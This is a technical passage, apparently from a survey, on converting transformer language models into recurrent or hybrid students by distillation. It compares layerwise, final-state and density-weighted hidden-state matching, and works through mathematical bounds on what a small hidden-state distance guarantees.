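| Perplexity | 15.74 | 14.01 | 14.16 | 14.47 | 15.08 | 15.99 | 25.71 |

A short alignment stage was better than none, and a long one took tokens away from more useful training. MOHAWK, RADLADS and the xLSTM recipe also use a short stage, with 8% to 15% of their tokens spent on alignment, while Llamba spends nearly half.

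Spending fewer tokens on alignment explains about half of the Mamba-2 student's advantage over plain linear attention. A student that kept linear attention and spent half its tokens on alignment had a perplexity of 14.89. The Mamba-2 student reached 14.47 with the same split, and cutting alignment to 10% of tokens lowered its perplexity to 14.01. Most of the benefit of Mamba-2's added parts came from the gate and the fading, while adding the convolution left perplexity unchanged.

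The student kept less of the teacher's ability than their perplexities, 14.01 and 13.86, suggest. The student trained for 9 billion tokens on the dataset used to measure perplexity, and the teacher had no such extra training. On ten benchmarks, the student averaged 42.6 and the teacher 45.3. The largest gap was on LAMBADA, where the student scored 32.7% and the teacher 42.1%. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this gap to recall, since the word to be predicted appears earlier in about 80% of the passages.

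The second part of this recipe, after the first billion tokens, uses no teacher, so the loss does not reward the student for matching Pythia's hidden states or output probabilities. Any resemblance that remains at the end comes from the copied weights and the short alignment stage, or from both models having learned to predict similar text.

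## Which layers and positions to match

Chattopadhyay and colleagues got better students by matching only the last hidden state, whereas most staged recipes begin by matching every replaced layer. This seems to contradict MOHAWK's results. The choice of layers also affects what we can infer from a good match, because a student trained only on the last hidden state can compute that state differently from the teacher.

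### Every layer or only the last

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared two losses on hybrids of Qwen3-8B. For a network of L blocks, the layerwise loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layers}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert \hat f_l(\hat H_{l-1}) - f_l(H_{l-1})\big\rVert^2,$$

and the final-state loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} = \big\lVert N(\hat H_L) - N(H_L)\big\rVert^2,$$

where N is the normalisation step before the output layer. Both losses are free-running.

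They tried each loss with three recurrent mixers: Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Gated KalmaNet. The last of these updates its memory by

$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - k_t g_t^\top) + v_t g_t^\top.$$

Gated DeltaNet erases along the current key, whereas Gated KalmaNet computes the direction $g_t$ from all the keys so far. This lets Gated KalmaNet write a new value with less damage to values stored under other keys, but it needs twice as much memory as the other two mixers.

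Every student kept half its attention layers. After alignment on 8K-token texts, the students trained on next-token prediction with texts of up to 128K tokens, and then on instructions. Their scores are averages over long-context tasks, with the most weight on the longest texts. The final-state loss gave scores 0.9% higher than the layerwise loss for Mamba-2, 1.9% higher for Gated DeltaNet and 7.9% higher for Gated KalmaNet.

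These are relative gains. The released instruction-tuned models of this size scored between 47 and 49 on the same tasks. If the models in the comparison scored in a similar range, the gains were roughly 0.4, 0.9 and 3.6 points. The comparison has only one student for each combination of mixer and loss, so the first two gains could be due to chance.

### Why matching every layer might hurt

Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that layerwise matching over-constrains the student. Each recurrent layer has only a fixed-size memory, but it has to imitate an attention layer with access to the whole text. The final-state loss lets the recurrent layers develop intermediate hidden states that suit them better.

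Suppose a recurrent layer can store only one of two numbers from an earlier token, a 3 and a 1. The teacher's hidden state contains both numbers halfway through the network, but only the 1 at the end. If the student is trained to match the halfway state, dropping the 3 adds 9 to the squared error and dropping the 1 adds only 1, so the loss favors keeping the 3. Matching only the final state favors keeping the 1, because dropping the 3 no longer adds any error.

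| Number the student keeps | Error halfway | Error at the end | Layerwise loss | Final-state loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The layerwise loss favours keeping the 3, even though the output doesn't depend on it, while the final-state loss favours keeping the 1. An exact match would bring both losses to zero, so they conflict only when the student's memory is too small to hold everything the teacher stores.

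If a shortage of memory were the whole problem, Mamba-2 should have gained the most from the looser loss, but it gained the least. Perhaps a mixer also needs control over what it keeps in memory to benefit from a looser loss. Mamba-2 has little of this control, and Gated KalmaNet has much more.

The two losses also differ in that the final-state loss compares normalised hidden states, while the formula for the layerwise loss contains no normalisation. Guigon and colleagues found that hidden states in Gemma 3 grow strongly from layer to layer. If the same is true of Qwen3, a few late layers could dominate the layerwise loss. *Joint Fine-Tuning and Conversion of Pre-trained Speech and Language Models* (He and Garner, 2024) normalises hidden states before matching them in its Mamba students, because training was otherwise unstable. Some of the final-state loss's advantage may therefore come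 from normalisation rather than from ignoring the other layers.

### Do the two results conflict?

The two experiments made different comparisons. Bick and colleagues added layerwise matching to logit distillation and found that the combination beat either alone. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced layerwise matching with an end-to-end loss. They conclude that a recipe like theirs can skip the layerwise stage, but they did not test layerwise matching followed by final-state matching, which would be the closest equivalent of MOHAWK.

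Results that address the same question mostly agree. When Bick and colleagues used only one kind of training at a time, logit distillation beat output matching for both Phi-Mamba and the hybrid, although it also trained more of the weights. Output matching did better only for the control student, which could match every target exactly. The over-constraint explanation predicts this pattern.

Four other differences could have made layerwise matching less useful in *Priming*. The first is the input to each layer. In MOHAWK, each layer receives the teacher's hidden states, so an error in one block affects only that block's loss. In a free-running student, each layer receives the previous student layer's output, so an error in the first block can persist through all 36 blocks of Qwen3-8B and be counted 36 times. The layerwise loss therefore weights errors in the early layers most heavily, and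 these are mostly the layers that Chattopadhyay and colleagues make recurrent. The attention layers they keep also add to the loss because their inputs are imperfect, whereas their error would be zero with the teacher's inputs.

Another difference is whether the student starts with copies of the teacher's attention projections. Layer matching seems to help largely by giving the student a good starting point, and copying the query, key, value and output weights already does part of that. Layer matching can still help after copying, though. Goldstein and colleagues copied these weights and still got a higher loss when they skipped output matching. In *HEED*, Liang and Jha (2026) also copied them into a student that kept a quarter of its attention layers. Matching mixer outputs before logit distillation raised the student's average score on ten benchmarks by 2.2 points, with the same total number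 of tokens.

When a student keeps half the attention layers, those layers probably have the attention patterns with the highest Hankel rank, so the recurrent layers have easier targets to match. But matching the teacher at every depth is also less necessary, because a later attention layer can attend to earlier tokens and recover information that a recurrent layer lost. A loss that requires matching at every depth may therefore waste memory. Phi-Mamba has no attention layers, so it can't recover lost information this way.

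The students in *Priming* also train for a long time after alignment. The released instruction-tuned models train on about 30 billion further tokens without a teacher, whereas MOHAWK uses 2.76 billion tokens of logit distillation. A better starting point can matter much less after a long run than after a short one. The benchmarks differ too, since Bick and colleagues used short texts.

The results are therefore compatible. Layerwise matching is useful preparation for a short conversion, especially when the new mixers start far from the teacher, but it is a poor substitute for an end-to-end loss. No experiment has varied the inputs, the copied weights, the number of attention layers and the length of training separately.

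Matching only the final hidden state gives weaker evidence about the student's intermediate hidden states. Chattopadhyay and colleagues freeze everything except the recurrent layers' parameters during alignment, so the copied feed-forward layers are still suited to inputs in the teacher's coordinates. But the loss doesn't penalise an intermediate hidden state that differs from the teacher's, as long as later layers correct it. Their comparison measured benchmark accuracy, so it doesn't show how far the intermediate hidden states moved.

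### Matching a teacher as it learns

Another way to loosen the constraint is to change the target during training. He and Garner converted models while fine-tuning them for a particular task, using a method called Cross-Architecture Layerwise Distillation (CALD). It adds a squared error on the hidden states after every block to the ordinary loss on the correct answers. The student is free-running, and its target can come from different versions of the teacher:

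- the final teacher, already fine-tuned for the task
- waypoints, which are checkpoints saved while the teacher was being fine-tuned
- the whole trajectory, with teacher and student learning side by side and the student always matching the current teacher

They also tried matching the final teacher for about the first 30% of training and then dropping the hidden-state loss.

They tested three conversions. The first turned RoBERTa, a language-understanding model, into a Linformer, which compresses a text's keys and values into a fixed number of slots. The second turned Pythia-1B into a Mamba language model, and the third replaced the mixers in the speech model Wav2Vec2 with Mamba-2 mixers. The table gives average accuracy on four tasks for RoBERTa and eight for Pythia, and word error rate for Wav2Vec2, where lower is better. The Pythia students trained on 6 billion tokens.

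| Hidden-state target | RoBERTa to Linformer | Pythia to Mamba | Wav2Vec2 to Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 51.4% | 11.29% |
| Final teacher throughout | 91.6% | 52.0% | 6.56% |
| Final teacher, then none | 89.9% | 52.5% | 6.41% |
| Waypoints | 92.1% | not tested | 6.92% |
| Whole trajectory | 92.5% | not tested | not tested |
| *Original transformer* | *93.8%* | *54.4%* | *6.24%* |

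Layerwise matching helped greatly in the first and third conversions. For RoBERTa, the best result exceeded the 92.3% achieved by a Linformer pre-trained from scratch. But the students with no hidden-state target learned only from the correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether matching every layer is better than matching only the last.

Following the teacher through fine-tuning helped RoBERTa's student. He and Garner think that fine-tuning erases some of what a model learned in pre-training, and that following the teacher from the beginning preserves more of it. The trajectory students started from the weights the teacher had before fine-tuning. A student that started from the same weights but matched the final teacher scored 91.4%, so the starting weights don't explain the gain. The gaps between the guided students are small, though, and He and Garner chose settings and checkpoints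 on the same validation data they used to report these scores.

Waypoints did not help the speech models. RoBERTa's hidden states change gradually during fine-tuning and stay fairly close to their starting values. Wav2Vec2's change much more, reaching an average cosine distance of 0.372 from the original after only 2,000 steps of speech-recognition training. An early checkpoint of the speech model is therefore a poor guide to the final one.

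The results for Pythia bear most directly on over-constraint, because all the attention layers became recurrent. LAMBADA, which depends on the wider context of a passage, shows a reversal as training gets longer:

| Hidden-state target | 1.5B tokens | 3B tokens | 6B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| Teacher throughout | 41.0% | 44.9% | 45.9% |
| Teacher, then none | 43.2% | 47.9% | 48.5% |

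Matching hidden states throughout training helped in the shortest runs and hurt in the longest. Matching early and then stopping worked best every time. This fits the view that layerwise matching gives a recurrent student a good start but later holds it back on tasks that need memory. These results cover only one benchmark and one model size, and the teacher was still well ahead at 56.2%. The Linformer students did worse after matching stopped, so stopping early doesn't suit every architecture.

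### Matching some positions more closely

All the losses so far give every token the same weight. Liang and Jha argue that this is a mistake when a student can't match every position, because some positions matter far more to the answer than others. Their evidence comes from a vision-language model, which receives an image as a sequence of patches alongside the text.

The teacher was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and the student had Mamba-2 in place of 75% of its attention layers. The student trained on the teacher's logits and the correct answers, with no hidden-state matching. It then scored within 2 points of the teacher on each of four visual-reasoning benchmarks. On OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, it scored 50.5 against the teacher's 63.8. For example, it could recognise a receipt but misread the digits.

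Liang and Jha then measured where the student's hidden states differed from the teacher's. They gave each image patch a density score $\rho$, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the patch's feature vector and those of the patches in the surrounding 3 × 3 square.

A patch of sky scores low because it resembles its neighbours, while a patch with a letter or a chart mark scores high. The feature vectors come from the model's image encoder, which the conversion leaves unchanged.

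The distance between student and teacher was 3.6 times larger for the densest 10% of patches than for the least dense 10%. Hiding the densest patches from the teacher also affected its answers 3.5 times as much as hiding the least dense. Density predicted the distance better than the layer's depth, the teacher's attention, or whether the token was text or image. Among patches where a text detector found no text, the ratios were still 2.9 and 2.2.

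The distance is a plain norm, so dense patches might show larger differences simply because their hidden states have larger magnitudes. Liang and Jha hypothesize instead that a fixed-size memory smooths away rare details more readily than repetitive background, but the measurements don't test this directly.

Their remedy is to weight the squared error at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HEED}} = \frac{1}{|S|\,T}\sum_{l\in S}\sum_{p=1}^{T} w(p)\,\lVert \hat h_{l,p} - h_{l,p}\rVert^2, \qquad w(p)\propto e^{2\tilde\rho(p)}.$$

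Here S is the set of layers at which they compare hidden states, one for each replaced attention layer, and $\tilde\rho$ is the density rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each image. The densest patch therefore gets about 7.4 times the weight of the least dense one. The weights average 1, so they change how much each position counts without increasing the total weight. Text tokens have no patch density, so they get a fixed value based on the image's average.

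The table compares four students trained on the same 2 billion tokens. Three of them use alignment, which takes up the first 40% of training.

| Alignment before logit distillation | OCRBench v2 | Six tasks needing detail | Four reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 71.77 | 69.95 |
| Mixer outputs | 53.1 | 75.10 | 70.45 |
| Hidden states, equal weights | 54.5 | 75.95 | 70.90 |
| Hidden states, density weights | 59.2 | 79.45 | 71.25 |
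| *Teacher* | *63.8* | *83.12* | *71.35* |

The full method recovered 8.7 of the 13.3 points lost on OCRBench v2. Reweighting accounted for 4.7 of those points, and the rest came from matching layers at all and from comparing hidden states instead of mixer outputs. Reweighting added an average of 4.8 points in shorter runs with three random seeds, and between 2.7 and 3.7 points with three other teachers.

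Liang and Jha also tested whether it matters which positions get extra weight. They gave a quarter of the positions five times the normal weight. The student scored 58.0 when these were the densest positions and 52.8 when they were random. Their baseline is puzzling because they use 50.5, the score with no alignment, although the loss with no extra weight should reduce to equal weighting, which scored 54.5. The random version scored below equal weighting, and they don't explain why. The comparison between dense and random positions doesn't depend on the baseline.

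Density is a cheap stand-in for how much each position matters to the output. Let R be the teacher's prediction loss and g its gradient with respect to the hidden state at one position. A small error Δ there changes R by about $g^\top\Delta$. If Δ is equally likely to point in any of d directions, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top\Delta)^2\big] = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{d}.$$

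The natural weight for a position is therefore the squared gradient norm, $\lVert g\rVert^2$. A student trained with these weights, summed over layers, scored 59.8 on OCRBench v2, only 0.6 more than with density, and took 58% more computing time. Gradient weights partly address the objection that squared error does not account for how the network uses its hidden states. However, they still weight all directions at a position equally, even though the output may be sensitive to only a few.

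The gradient formula would apply unchanged to a text-only student, but the density score would not, because it depends on neighbouring patches in an image. The tokens that matter most might be names, numbers and other items that could be needed to answer a later question, though Liang and Jha did not test this.

### Penalising alignment

The experiments above reward alignment and then check whether performance improves. They can't show that alignment caused the improvement, since the same training may have improved alignment and performance separately. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, instead penalised alignment while a damaged model recovered.

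In their experiments, the teacher is an earlier, undamaged copy of the student, so both have the same architecture. The damage came from further fine-tuning that made the model forget a task, from quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits), or from pruning (removing weights). The student then learned to match the teacher's output probabilities on text that the student itself had written. For the test of causation, Liu and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the CKA between the two models' last hidden states:

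$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{CKA}(\hat H_L, H_L).$$

They ran this on Qwen3.5-9B with three random seeds and measured how much accuracy the student regained on science questions.

| λ | CKA after forgetting and recovery | Points regained | CKA after quantisation and recovery | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 6.5 | 0.99 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 5.7 | 0.37 | 6.8 |
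| 0.3 | 0.14 | 2.9 | 0.33 | 6.1 |

(The quantisation gains are averages of the scores for each seed. The paper's own summary gives 8.3 and 6.7 for the first and last rows, which don't agree with those scores.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment plays a functional role in recovery from forgetting and quantisation, because a stronger penalty on alignment led to less recovery. But the students regained much of their accuracy even after CKA had collapsed. With the weaker penalty, the student that had forgotten the task regained 88% as much accuracy as it did without a penalty, a difference of 0.8 points, or about four of the 507 test questions.

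Recovery also didn't follow CKA closely. For one seed, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased CKA slightly, from 0.125 to 0.146, but turned a gain of 4.1 points into a loss of 0.4. The stronger penalty may have interfered with training in some other way. Applying a penalty of similar strength to something unrelated to the teacher would help test this.

The student's output probabilities matched the teacher's almost as closely under the penalty, even though CKA fell so far, possibly because CKA depends mostly on high-variance directions. A student could lower CKA by adding large variation in directions that barely affect its outputs, while keeping the information that determines its predictions.

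Before recovery, the models that had forgotten the science task had lost an average of 4.7 points, but their CKA with the teacher was still about 0.98. Pruned models could also recover without moving closer to the teacher. After 40% pruning, a different model, Gemma-4-12B, rose from 42.4% to 45.8% on science questions while its CKA fell from 0.856 to 0.851.

A converted model might depend on alignment more than these students did. The students started with all their layers working, whereas a new recurrent mixer has to learn to produce inputs that the copied layers can use. Liu and colleagues also penalised mismatch only in the last hidden state, so their experiment doesn't show whether a recurrent student needs to match its teacher's intermediate hidden states.

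## What a small hidden-state distance guarantees

Short proofs can establish some consequences of a small distance between hidden states. These guarantees are strongest for a single token whose error is known, and weaker when the distance is an average or when each layer was tested separately.

### Reading the teacher's features from the student

A linear probe reads a feature from a hidden state h by computing $w^\top h + b$. If the student's hidden state is $\hat h = h + e$, the probe's reading changes by

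$$|w^\top \hat h - w^\top h| = |w^\top e| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert.$$

A linear probe that classifies by sign gives the same answer for both models whenever $|w^\top h + b| > \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert$. This condition holds when the error $e$ is shorter than the margin, which is the distance from the teacher's hidden state $h$ to the probe's decision boundary. For example, with a margin of 0.5 and an error of length 0.2, the teacher's probe gives the same answer on the student without retraining. The guarantee applies to every linear probe, including ones that nobody has trained yet.

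The change in the reading reaches the bound only when the error points along w. In 2,048 dimensions, an error in a random direction typically changes the reading by about 1/45 as much.

The output layer is also a set of linear readouts, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the student keeps the teacher's output matrix U, an error e in the final hidden state changes the logits by $Ue$. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions is at most half the squared distance between their logits. It follows that

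$$\mathrm{KL} \le \tfrac12 \lVert U\rVert^2\,\lVert e\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert U\rVert$ is the largest factor by which U can stretch a vector. A close enough match at the last layer therefore guarantees similar predictions. A match at a middle layer doesn't, because the student's later layers may process the same hidden state differently.

Training losses are averages, so they give weaker guarantees. If the average squared length of the error is $\varepsilon^2$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon^2/m^2$ of tokens can have errors of length $m$ or more. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, the probe's answer can change on at most 4% of tokens. But those tokens may be the important ones. In Liang and Jha's vision-language student, errors were largest on the image patches that mattered most to the answer.

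The probe bound also requires the plain distance between hidden states to be small. If only the Procrustes distance is small, the probe must be rotated before it will work on the student. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports a failure that may have this cause. In the teacher, the distance of a hidden state from the average of each known class could reveal unfamiliar network traffic. Students trained to match the teacher's pairwise similarities retained less of this signal than students trained on logits. The study's explanation is that similarities between examples don't fix where each class lies, though its experiments used only one untuned weight for the similarity loss.

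### How an average can hide a lost feature

Suppose the teacher's hidden states have a total variance of 100, and one feature takes the values +1 and −1 equally often along a direction u. The feature's variance is 1, or 1% of the total. A student that reproduces everything except this feature has a relative squared error of only 1%, but a probe along u outputs 0 for every token. If later layers use the feature to choose between French and English, the student has lost the information it needs for that choice.

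Another student could have the same total squared error, and therefore the same mean squared error, spread evenly over 1,000 directions. Its squared error along u would be 0.001, a typical deviation of about 0.03, so the probe would still separate +1 from −1 almost perfectly. CKA is even less sensitive to the lost feature when a few directions hold most of the variance, as one would expect from the work of Cloos and colleagues on brain recordings.

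*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar only if each contains all the information about the input that the other does, regardless of how much variance that information accounts for. The student with the missing feature fails this test unless it stores the same information elsewhere. However, a student that shrank the feature to a thousandth of its size would pass, even though layers copied from the teacher would barely respond to the feature.

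*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA measures the average agreement between linear readouts from two networks. Both readouts are fitted to the same target z, which assigns one number to each input, with a penalty on large weights. Their agreement is the product of the two networks' predictions, summed over inputs. Linear CKA equals this sum averaged over random targets and normalised, provided the targets have equal variance for every input and no correlation between inputs.

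Real features usually take similar values on similar inputs, so they are rarely like these random targets. A high CKA therefore shows that the two networks support similar readouts on average over random targets, but not that any particular feature is readable from both.

Changing the penalty on the readout gives other measures. One choice gives canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which pairs directions in the two sets of hidden states so that each pair is as strongly correlated as possible. CCA ignores how much variance a direction has. But any average over many features can hide the loss of one. If one of 1,000 directions is lost and the rest match perfectly, the average squared correlation is still 0.999.

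Harvey and colleagues also derive the worst case over all targets, which is the smallest eigenvalue of $\tfrac12(K\hat K + \hat K K)$, where K and $\hat K$ are the two networks' normalised Gram matrices. This worst case isn't useful when there are more tokens than dimensions, because some targets then can't be read from the teacher itself, and even a perfect copy scores zero. A more useful check is to choose features that matter and test a probe for each one. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixed sets of targets as a direction for future work.

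Their last result compares the Procrustes distance P with D, the root-mean-square difference between the two networks' readouts. When both sets of hidden states are scaled to the same total size,

$$\frac{P^4}{R} \le D^2 \le \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}.$$

A small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but the converse depends on R, the participation ratio of $K - \hat K$. R measures roughly how many dimensions the difference between the networks is spread over. If $D^2 = 0.04$, the Procrustes distance is at most 0.53 when R = 2, but could be as large as 1.19 when R = 50, where the maximum possible distance is 1.41. Cloos and colleagues likewise found that a high Procrustes score meant a high CKA but not the reverse.

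### How errors build up across layers

A distance measured with teacher-fed layers omits the errors that each layer will inherit when the student runs by itself. Let $e_l$ be the size of the error in the student's hidden states after block l, taken over the whole text. Suppose each block makes an error of at most δ when it receives the teacher's hidden states, and can enlarge a difference between two inputs by at most a factor L. (L is called the block's Lipschitz constant.) Adding the inherited and new errors gives

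$$e_l \le L\,e_{l-1} + \delta.$$

The student copies the teacher's token embeddings, so $e_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality n times gives

$$e_n \le \delta\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}) = \delta\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The table shows the bound for 24 blocks with δ = 0.01, in units where the teacher's hidden states have size 1.

| L | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.092 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 |
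| 1.1 | 0.885 |
| 1.2 | 3.92 |

With L = 1.1, blocks that are each accurate to 1% could together produce an error almost as large as the hidden state. Errors from early blocks contribute most to the bound because more blocks can enlarge them. The first 12 blocks account for 76% of it.

A transformer block adds its output to its input, so a natural form for L is 1 + K, where K bounds how strongly the added part responds to a change in the input. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a bound for quantized transformers that multiplies the factors 1 + K across layers. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) also gives the upper bound for a network with residual connections as the product of its blocks' constants.

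Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound. *BALF* (2025), which compresses networks by replacing their weight matrices with low-rank ones, describes a similar bound as informative but not practical, because multiplying worst cases makes it looser with depth. If the errors from the 24 blocks pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.21 instead of 0.885, even if every block enlarged them by the full factor of 1.1.

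Conversions show a large gap between matching a teacher's layers and matching the whole model. *LoLCATs* trained linear-attention layers on the teacher's inputs to stop errors from spreading during training. Across two language models and two feature maps, perplexity was between 18.9 and 79.3 when the new layers ran together. Brief end-to-end training of only about 0.2% of the parameters reduced it to between 3.0 and 4.1. The layer training still helped, since models that skipped it started with perplexities in the hundreds or thousands and finished between 4.9 and 16.1.

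Results from Bick and colleagues suggest that the damage mainly affects tasks that need context. When part of Phi-Mamba's token budget was moved from teacher-fed output matching to logit distillation, its LAMBADA score rose from 18.9% to 50.6%, while its ARC-Easy score hardly changed. Inherited errors are a plausible cause, though some of the mixers may also have been poor matches on their own.

Work on quantisation suggests another remedy: fitting each block using the output of the blocks already quantised. *Activation Sensitivity* explains that the new block then compensates for part of the earlier error. A student's blocks could likewise be trained one after another, with the student's hidden states as input and the teacher's as the target. Free-running losses also use the student's own hidden states as input, but train all blocks at once. A distance measured in a free-running student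 already includes the errors inherited from earlier blocks, so it needs no accumulation bound.

### Do matching outputs imply matching hidden states?

If matching outputs forced the hidden states to match, logit distillation would align the two models without a separate loss. For the last hidden state, this is true when the outputs match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models of the form

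$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)},$$

where f(x) is the final hidden state for the text x and g(y) is the output layer's vector for token y. Most language models have this form. The theorem, which Nielsen and colleagues take from earlier work, assumes that the final hidden states and the output vectors each vary in every direction of the space, a condition called diversity. If two models with final hidden states of the same width then give identical probabilities for every input, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map.

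The proof is short. Choose a reference token $y_0$. The log-probability of y minus that of $y_0$ equals $f(x)^\top(g(y)-g(y_0))$. Diversity makes it possible to choose as many tokens as the hidden state has dimensions so that the vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ form an invertible matrix G. If the other model has hidden state $f'$ and matrix $G'$, equal probabilities mean that

$$G^\top f(x) = G'^\top f'(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x) = (G^\top)^{-1}G'^\top f'(x).$$

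The proof doesn't depend on how either model computes its final hidden state, so it applies when one is a transformer and the other is a recurrent model. If the student keeps the teacher's output layer, G and G′ are the same, and the final hidden states must be identical.

The guarantee fails when the predictions are only close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map brings their final hidden states close together. They build such a pair by rearranging one model's output vectors and moving its hidden states to match. Both models favour the same label for each input but rank the unlikely labels differently. The longer the output vectors, the more certain both models are, and the less these differences add to the KL divergence. In their numerical example, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the average CCA correlation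 stayed near 0.001.

Sharing an output layer doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a teacher gives one of two tokens a probability of 99.99% and its student gives it 99%. The KL divergence is only about 0.009, but the difference between the two tokens' logits is 9.2 in the teacher and 4.6 in the student. The teacher's hidden state therefore has twice as large a component as the student's along the direction that separates the two tokens. If this ratio varies from text to text, no single linear map can correct it.

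Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final hidden states. In one model, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another, it lay between those for cars and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the average correlation was 0.55. The experiment shows that models with similar test losses can have different hidden states, but it isn't a natural example of the theorem because the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, which is not small.

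Other ways of comparing predictions do give a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the hidden states is at most 2Mε, where M is the width. Since that measure can't exceed 1, the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00024 for a width of 2,048.

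*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up to this work, uses the average squared difference between logits, $d^2$. It proves that

$$\text{average CCA correlation} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu},$$

where μ is the variance of the teacher's logits in the least variable of the M directions they occupy. A small logit difference therefore guarantees linearly similar hidden states, provided that μ isn't tiny.

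A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit difference only if every probability in both models is at least some number τ. Even then,

$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. That is too large for the bound to have any practical value for a language model.

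The same study tested the difference on images of birds. Its teachers learned to encode both the species and an attribute such as crest colour in final hidden states of ten numbers. Students trained with KL divergence predicted the species well, but a linear classifier identified the attribute from their hidden states at only slightly above the chance rate of about 3%. For students trained on the absolute difference between logits, the classifier's accuracy was within 17 percentage points of its accuracy for the teacher.

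However, the students trained on logits also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise KL divergence. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from how well each student learned, so students with equally close predictions might differ less. All the students were image classifiers, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a converted language model.

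### Why intermediate layers have more freedom

The identifiability theorem covers only the last hidden state, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the extension to earlier layers as an open problem. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, solve a simpler case completely. They study a network with two linear layers,

$$h = W_1x, \qquad y = W_2h,$$

whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of its input and output. The network is trained by squared error and reaches the lowest possible loss.

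For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden states but not the output. Braun and colleagues derive a formula for every optimal pair of weight matrices and conclude that the hidden states can be almost arbitrary. To demonstrate this, they chose weights that solved the task perfectly and made the hidden states of a set of items form the outline of an elephant.

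Determining the hidden states requires a further condition. One option is to choose the solution with the smallest weights, measured by $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$. Another is to minimise the size of the hidden states plus the size of $W_2$. Either condition, together with the training data, determines the hidden states up to a rotation or reflection. The two conditions can lead to different hidden states, so two networks need not match even if each satisfies one of them.

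A network with one input and one hidden number shows why small weights matter. Let $W_1 = a$ and $W_2 = 1/a$, so that the output equals the input and the hidden state is $ax$. Small independent errors in the two weights produce an output error with variance proportional to $a^2 + 1/a^2$. The sum is about 100 when $a$ is 10, and reaches its minimum of 2 when $a$ is 1 or −1. Minimizing the effect of weight noise therefore fixes the hidden state up to its sign. Noise in the input doesn't constrain $a$, because it is multiplied by $W_2W_1$, which is 1 for every $a$.

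Braun and colleagues prove general versions of both statements, and also that minimising the error on new data doesn't determine the hidden states. They suggest that separately trained networks often resemble each other because training favours solutions with small weights, not because the task requires a particular representation.

Nonlinear networks have some of the same freedom. In a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues rearranged the hidden states of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. This preserved only the predicted classes, not all the probabilities. Other changes, such as duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, preserved the output exactly.

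Some conversions freeze the copied weights, which removes much of this freedom. In the two-layer example, if $W_2$ is frozen, a change Δ in the hidden state leaves the output unchanged only when $W_2\Delta = 0$. Close predictions are therefore weaker evidence about the intermediate hidden states when all of the student's weights were trained than when the copied weights were frozen.

### Inputs unlike those used for the measurement

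All these guarantees depend on the inputs used to measure the distance. Suppose the average squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ on one collection of texts, and no text is more than $r$ times as common in actual use as in that collection. The average squared error in use is then at most $r\varepsilon^2$. If the student receives a kind of text that the collection didn't contain, $r$ is infinite and there is no bound. The identifiability theorem is restricted in the same way, since equal predictions on short texts imply a linear relation only between the hidden states for short texts.

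Long contexts are an important case. In a study of hybrid linear attention, Chen and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B with and without keeping a quarter of its attention layers. The table gives average accuracy on common-sense tasks, which use short texts, and on finding an item hidden in longer texts.

| Model | Common-sense tasks | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
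| Transformer teacher | 58.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 38.6 |
| Hybrid student | 55.9 | 94.9 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 79.9 |
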